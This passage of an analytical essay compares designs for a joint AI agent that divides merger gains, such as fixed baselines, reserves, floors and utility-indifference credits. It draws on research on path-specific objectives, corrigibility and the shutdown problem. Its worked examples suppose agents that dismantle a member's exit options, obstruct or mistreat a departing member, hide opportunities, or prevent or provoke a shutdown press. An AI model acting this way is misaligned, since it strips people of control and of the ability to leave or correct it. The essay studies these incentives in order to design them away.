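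Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns a reward of 10. The agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long way and earns 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

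Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose default values for the delicate part: simulate a trustworthy policy, use a rule for how that part usually changes, or hold it at its current value. The third is a problem for a joint agent, because if it holds exit payoffs at their current values, next year's baseline includes any damage from this year's decision. The agent would not dismantle A's factory in order to lower the baseline, but if it dismantled the factory for another reason, its score would rise the following year.

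The designers could instead set the baseline at each member's exit payoff in a world where the agent had done nothing since the merger. This keeps old damage out of the baseline, but it leaves out the agent's good effects too. Suppose A's exit payoff would have fallen to 10 without the agent, but roads that the agent built have raised it to 60. The agent subtracts 10 from each member's payoff and offers 50 to both. A leaves because exit gives it 60, which could also happen under a fixed baseline.

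"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous after a merger. Once A has handed over its machines, its exit payoff might be zero if the agent keeps them idle, or 20 if the default is to return them. The choice of default moves 10 units between A and B.

### Who estimates what would have happened

Nobody can observe what A could have got in a world where the joint agent did nothing. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot identify the effects their method needs, except those one step ahead. A simulation can supply the rest, but only under further assumptions about how the world works.

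Someone therefore has to build the simulation. The joint agent would still gain by underestimating exit payoffs, and each member would gain by overstating its own exit payoff. An outside estimator might have no stake in the result, but it would need to understand the economy about as well as the agent does.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give an example where the counterfactual is easy to estimate. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If it earns a reward for each sale, it gives everybody a wristband. They propose rewarding sales according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. That counterfactual depends only on the customer's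 age. A member's exit payoff after ten years of merger is harder to estimate because it depends on markets, technology and other people's choices.

Using a counterfactual exit payoff is unsuitable when people need the actual exit to give them control over the agent. If the agent has reduced A's real exit payoff to zero, a counterfactual payoff of 20 can still guide the division, but it gives A no power to leave.

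### Damage as a side effect

Removing the incentive to cause damage doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid it. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, recommendation systems chose articles for ten types of user, whose interests shifted towards whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed this shift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it, because even random recommendations caused some shift. The method makes an agent safe only if undirected behaviour is unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues consider this hard to prove.

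Suppose one production plan yields 100 units and leaves A's factory standing, while another yields 100.1 units but dismantles the factory, cutting A's exit payoff from 20 to 0. An agent that counts A's exit payoff as 20 under both plans chooses the second, removing all of A's protection to gain 0.1 units.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later connected the method to intention. Under its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. By that definition, the agent in this example doesn't intend to weaken A's exit, but A's exit payoff falls just as far.

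*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a related approach, in which the agent plans its actions in an edited model of the world. The designers can always make the agent indifferent to something by editing this model. In the extreme case they delete every source of utility, but that leaves the agent with no goal. The challenge is to remove the unwanted incentive while keeping the agent useful.

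### Keeping exit resources out of reach

Members could keep the machines, land or money they would need to leave, and give the joint agent no access to them. A's exit payoff would then depend on barriers like those in Critch's account of a protected fallback.

Holding back reserves to protect exit payoffs shrinks the common pool. Suppose A and B hold back enough to secure exit payoffs of 20 and 10, which reduces the total they can share from 100 to 85. Each gets their exit payoff plus half of the remaining 55, so A gets 47.5 and B gets 37.5. If they had committed everything and the agent had then cut both exit payoffs to zero without destroying any output, each would have got 50. The reserves leave A better off only if the agent would have destroyed more than 5 units to make the cuts, and B only if it would have destroyed more than 25. Members might still want reserves as insurance against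 an agent that pushes exit payoffs below zero.

A live baseline removes some of the agent's opportunities to worsen A's exit, but not its incentive to do so. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on restraining a system that would resist its creators if it could, because a very capable system may get around restraints that look solid to people. The joint agent can also make A's reserve worthless without touching it. If A keeps a factory but the agent controls the factory's only customers, the agent can have them stop buying.

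A live baseline also gives members a reason to keep adding to their reserves. In the example above, reserves reduce the pool by half a unit for each unit of exit payoff they secure. At that rate, one more unit of exit payoff for A raises A's share by 0.25 units and lowers B's by 0.75. A would keep adding to its reserve until each further unit of exit payoff reduced the pool by a full unit. A fixed baseline removes this incentive once the members have recorded it.

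Forethought proposes a cap on what parties can commit for a different reason. It wants to limit the damage from unwise deals, and suggests, for instance, that nobody should be able to stake more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. For a joint agent, such a cap would guarantee large reserves. But if the 70-unit gain from the merger were proportional to what the members committed, a 10% cap would reduce it to 7 units. A would get 23.5 and B 13.5, barely more than they could get alone.

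The same paper also suggests the opposite approach, in which states merge overlapping functions and become increasingly reliant on each other to make a deal between them hold. It cites the European Union, whose early members explicitly aimed to make conflict less thinkable. Mutual dependence makes a merger more stable by making exit worse for members, so they cannot have the full benefit of both dependence and reserves.

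### Using exit payoffs only as floors

Suppose the agent subtracts recorded deadlock payoffs and uses exit payoffs only to set the minimum each member must accept. It then gains from lowering an exit payoff only where that minimum affects the division. In the running example, with deadlock payoffs of zero, neither member's minimum affects the division.

The table shows how many of the 100 units the agent would destroy to cut A's exit payoff to zero, if B's exit payoff and both deadlock payoffs are zero.

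| A's exit payoff | Units destroyed if the agent subtracts it | Units destroyed if it is only a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 2 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 90 | 90 | 40 |

So floors work well for members with modest alternatives but badly for a member that could do very well elsewhere, which is also the member most likely to leave.

Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the agent's incentive depends more on how the designers define the score. Suppose they record an ideal payoff of 100 for each member and set the score to the smaller of the members' fractions of their ideal payoffs. With a floor of 60 for A, B gets 40 and the score is 0.4. The agent would destroy up to 20 units to remove the floor, ten times as many as under the Nash product. If the designers instead let A's floor limit B's ideal payoff, the agent would gain by improving A's exit. For example, raising A's exit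 payoff from 0 to 40 would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.625.

Floors also fail when the members should separate. For example, if the exit payoffs are 80 and 30, the merger's 100 units cannot meet both floors. With deadlock payoffs of zero, a breakup scores 80 × 30 = 2,400. The agent can score 2,500 by cutting A's exit payoff to 50 or less and keeping the members together at 50 each, so it would do this even though A would lose 30 units and B would gain only 20.

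### Fallbacks that leave out threats

Some solutions give less weight to threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, starts from the CoCo value. In this solution, the fallback is the outcome of an imagined contest in which each party tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. The parties then choose whatever produces the most money in total and split the gain over that fallback equally. If one party acquires a way to hurt the other that costs it nothing, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the first party can demand $500. Each party therefore has a reason to invent worse and worse ways to hurt the other, even if it never uses them.

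Diffractor traces this problem to an axiom that gaining options should never leave a party worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver sometimes swerve too. An extra option can therefore reasonably make a party worse off, so Diffractor drops the axiom.

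The proposed replacement is a fallback in which neither party would gain by changing its own behaviour if talks really failed. The parties may coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, which makes the fallback a correlated equilibrium. They then maximize the total and split the surplus equally, as before.

In the running example, suppose B can obstruct A's departure, reducing A's exit payoff from 20 to 0 and its own from 10 to 5. If this threat sets the baseline, A gets 47.5 and B gets 52.5. Under Diffractor's rule, the threat doesn't count, because B would rather have 10 than 5 if the talks failed. The baseline stays at 20 and 10, so A gets 55 and B gets 45.

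This handles threats between members better than threats from the joint agent. An agent that keeps departed members in its Nash product loses nothing by obstructing A, so a fallback in which it obstructs A passes Diffractor's test. A fallback that reflects real damage also passes, because if the agent has dismantled A's factory, A gets nothing even from its best response to a breakdown.

Diffractor calls the proposal "fairly dissatisfying" and raises two big problems. There are usually many correlated equilibria and no principled way to choose a fair one. With more than two parties, what a group could get is also unclear, because it depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights. Diffractor is still confident that the approach addresses the core issue but asks readers to treat the question as open.

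One commenter doubts that such threats are as hypothetical as Diffractor suggests, because an agent that can choose any policy might decide in advance to carry out the harmful action if bargaining fails. The commenter would prefer a baseline that reflects what really happens after a breakdown, but notes that nobody learns the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoid, so they might have to let some negotiations fail to find out.

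Another proposal is to average the divisions that would result if each party in turn made the first demand. On many frontiers, the disagreement point then matters only if it limits how much a party can demand, as it does in the running example. A could demand 90 and B could demand 80, so the average gives A 55 and B 45. If the agent cuts A's exit payoff to zero, B can demand all 100 and the average becomes 45 for A and 55 for B, the same change as under Nash. Equal sacrifice, which encouraged the least arming in the 2002 model, also gives these divisions on a straight frontier.

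A less sensitive division rule would not be enough on its own, because the agent acts on its score. The designers would also need a score that doesn't rise when the baseline falls.

### Compensating the agent when a member leaves

The agent would have no reason to keep A from leaving if its score were the same whether A left or stayed. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced this idea with a scenario in which people guard an AI with explosives. The AI would normally try to take control of the detonator, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

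Armstrong and O'Rourke create such indifference with a corrective reward. When an agent switches from one reward function to another, it receives the future reward it could have expected under the old function, minus what it expects under the new one. A joint agent could similarly receive a credit when A leaves that would make its score for a breakup equal to its score for staying together.

The credit has to be the right size. Soares and colleagues proved this for an agent with a shutdown button, in a model where the agent acts, the programmers may press the button, and the agent acts again. If the agent's score for shutting down is too low, it will accept a loss to prevent the press. If the score is too high, the agent will accept a loss to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm the programmers.

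We can apply their model to the running example with a fixed baseline. Suppose A has a 50% chance of leaving if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent can obstruct A, which lowers the chance to 10%, or mistreat A, which raises it to 90%. Either action reduces the score for staying together from 1,225 to 1,125. The table shows the agent's expected score if its total score after A leaves, including the credit, is 900, 1,225 or 1,300.

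| Action | Departure scores 900 | Departure scores 1,225 | Departure scores 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave A alone | 1,062.5 | 1,225 | 1,262.5 |
| Obstruct A | 1,102.5 | 1,135 | 1,142.5 |
| Mistreat A | 922.5 | 1,215 | 1,282.5 |

The agent leaves A alone only if a departure scores between 1,000 and 1,250. The range would be narrower if the agent lost less by obstructing or mistreating A.

Even the right credit removes only the indirect incentive to worsen exit. With a live baseline, cutting A's exit payoff from 20 to 0 raises the score for staying by 800, to 2,025. The credit rises by the same amount, so the agent gains 800 whether or not A leaves.

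Indifference also removes the agent's incentive to keep the merger together. Suppose the baseline is fixed and A's exit payoff rises to 60. The agent could keep A by giving it 60, which scores 1,200. But if it offers 55 and A leaves, the credit brings its score to 1,225, so it lets A go and the members' total falls from 100 to 70.

The timing of the credit also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the agent's reward for shutting down equals what it would expect after reaching the point where someone can press the button, so the agent may still have a reason to avoid that point. Suppose A must give notice before leaving, and the disruption would reduce the agent's expected score from 1,225 to 900. If the agent calculates the credit after the notice, it is indifferent to the departure but would still try to stop A from giving notice, for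 example by hiding better opportunities.

An indifferent agent may not protect the credit scheme. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that a corrective reward "isn't stable", because deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest changing the formula slightly to make the reward more stable.

Utility indifference may also fail to keep departure possible. *Human Control* (2023) shows that it guarantees only a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions, and only if, among other conditions, the agent can still obey later however it behaved earlier. If a joint agent has already dismantled everything A needs to leave, being indifferent to whether A leaves does not restore A's exit.

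Researchers disagree about how much of this problem indifference solves. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the goal as an agent that switches goals when a button is pressed, preserves the button, and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. It calls this an open problem, though one forum contributor has since argued that indifference with a known refinement solves the narrow version. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give something up to do so. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains the difficulty intuitively. An agent that won't give anything up to cause or prevent a press must be indifferent between the button being pressed and not being pressed, or have no preference, yet it still has to care about what happens in each case.

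### Which incentive each design removes

| Design | Direct incentive | Indirect incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Removed, but returns before renegotiation | Remains |
| Exit payoffs as if the agent had not acted | Removed if the estimates are independent | Removed if the agent also predicts departures from these estimates |
| Reserves out of reach | Remains, with fewer ways to act on it | Remains, with fewer ways to act on it |
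| Floors only | Removed where floors don't affect the division | Remains |
| Fallbacks without threats | Remains for real damage and for threats that cost the agent nothing | Remains |
| Compensation for departures | Remains with a live baseline | Removed if the credit is exact |

Only the counterfactual design can remove both incentives by itself. Combining a fixed baseline with exact compensation can also remove both, but an agent built that way would let A leave for 60 when it could have kept A by giving B 5 units less.

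A participation constraint could prevent this loss. The members could record the baseline of 20 and 10, and have an independent estimator set A's floor at what A could get by leaving if the agent had not interfered. When A's exit payoff rises to 60, the agent must then offer A at least 60, and making A's actual exit worse doesn't lower the floor. If the floors reach 80 and 30, no division of 100 units meets both, so the agreement would have to provide for ending the merger. The agent could no longer gain by changing A's actual exit, but it could still gain by influencing the estimator.
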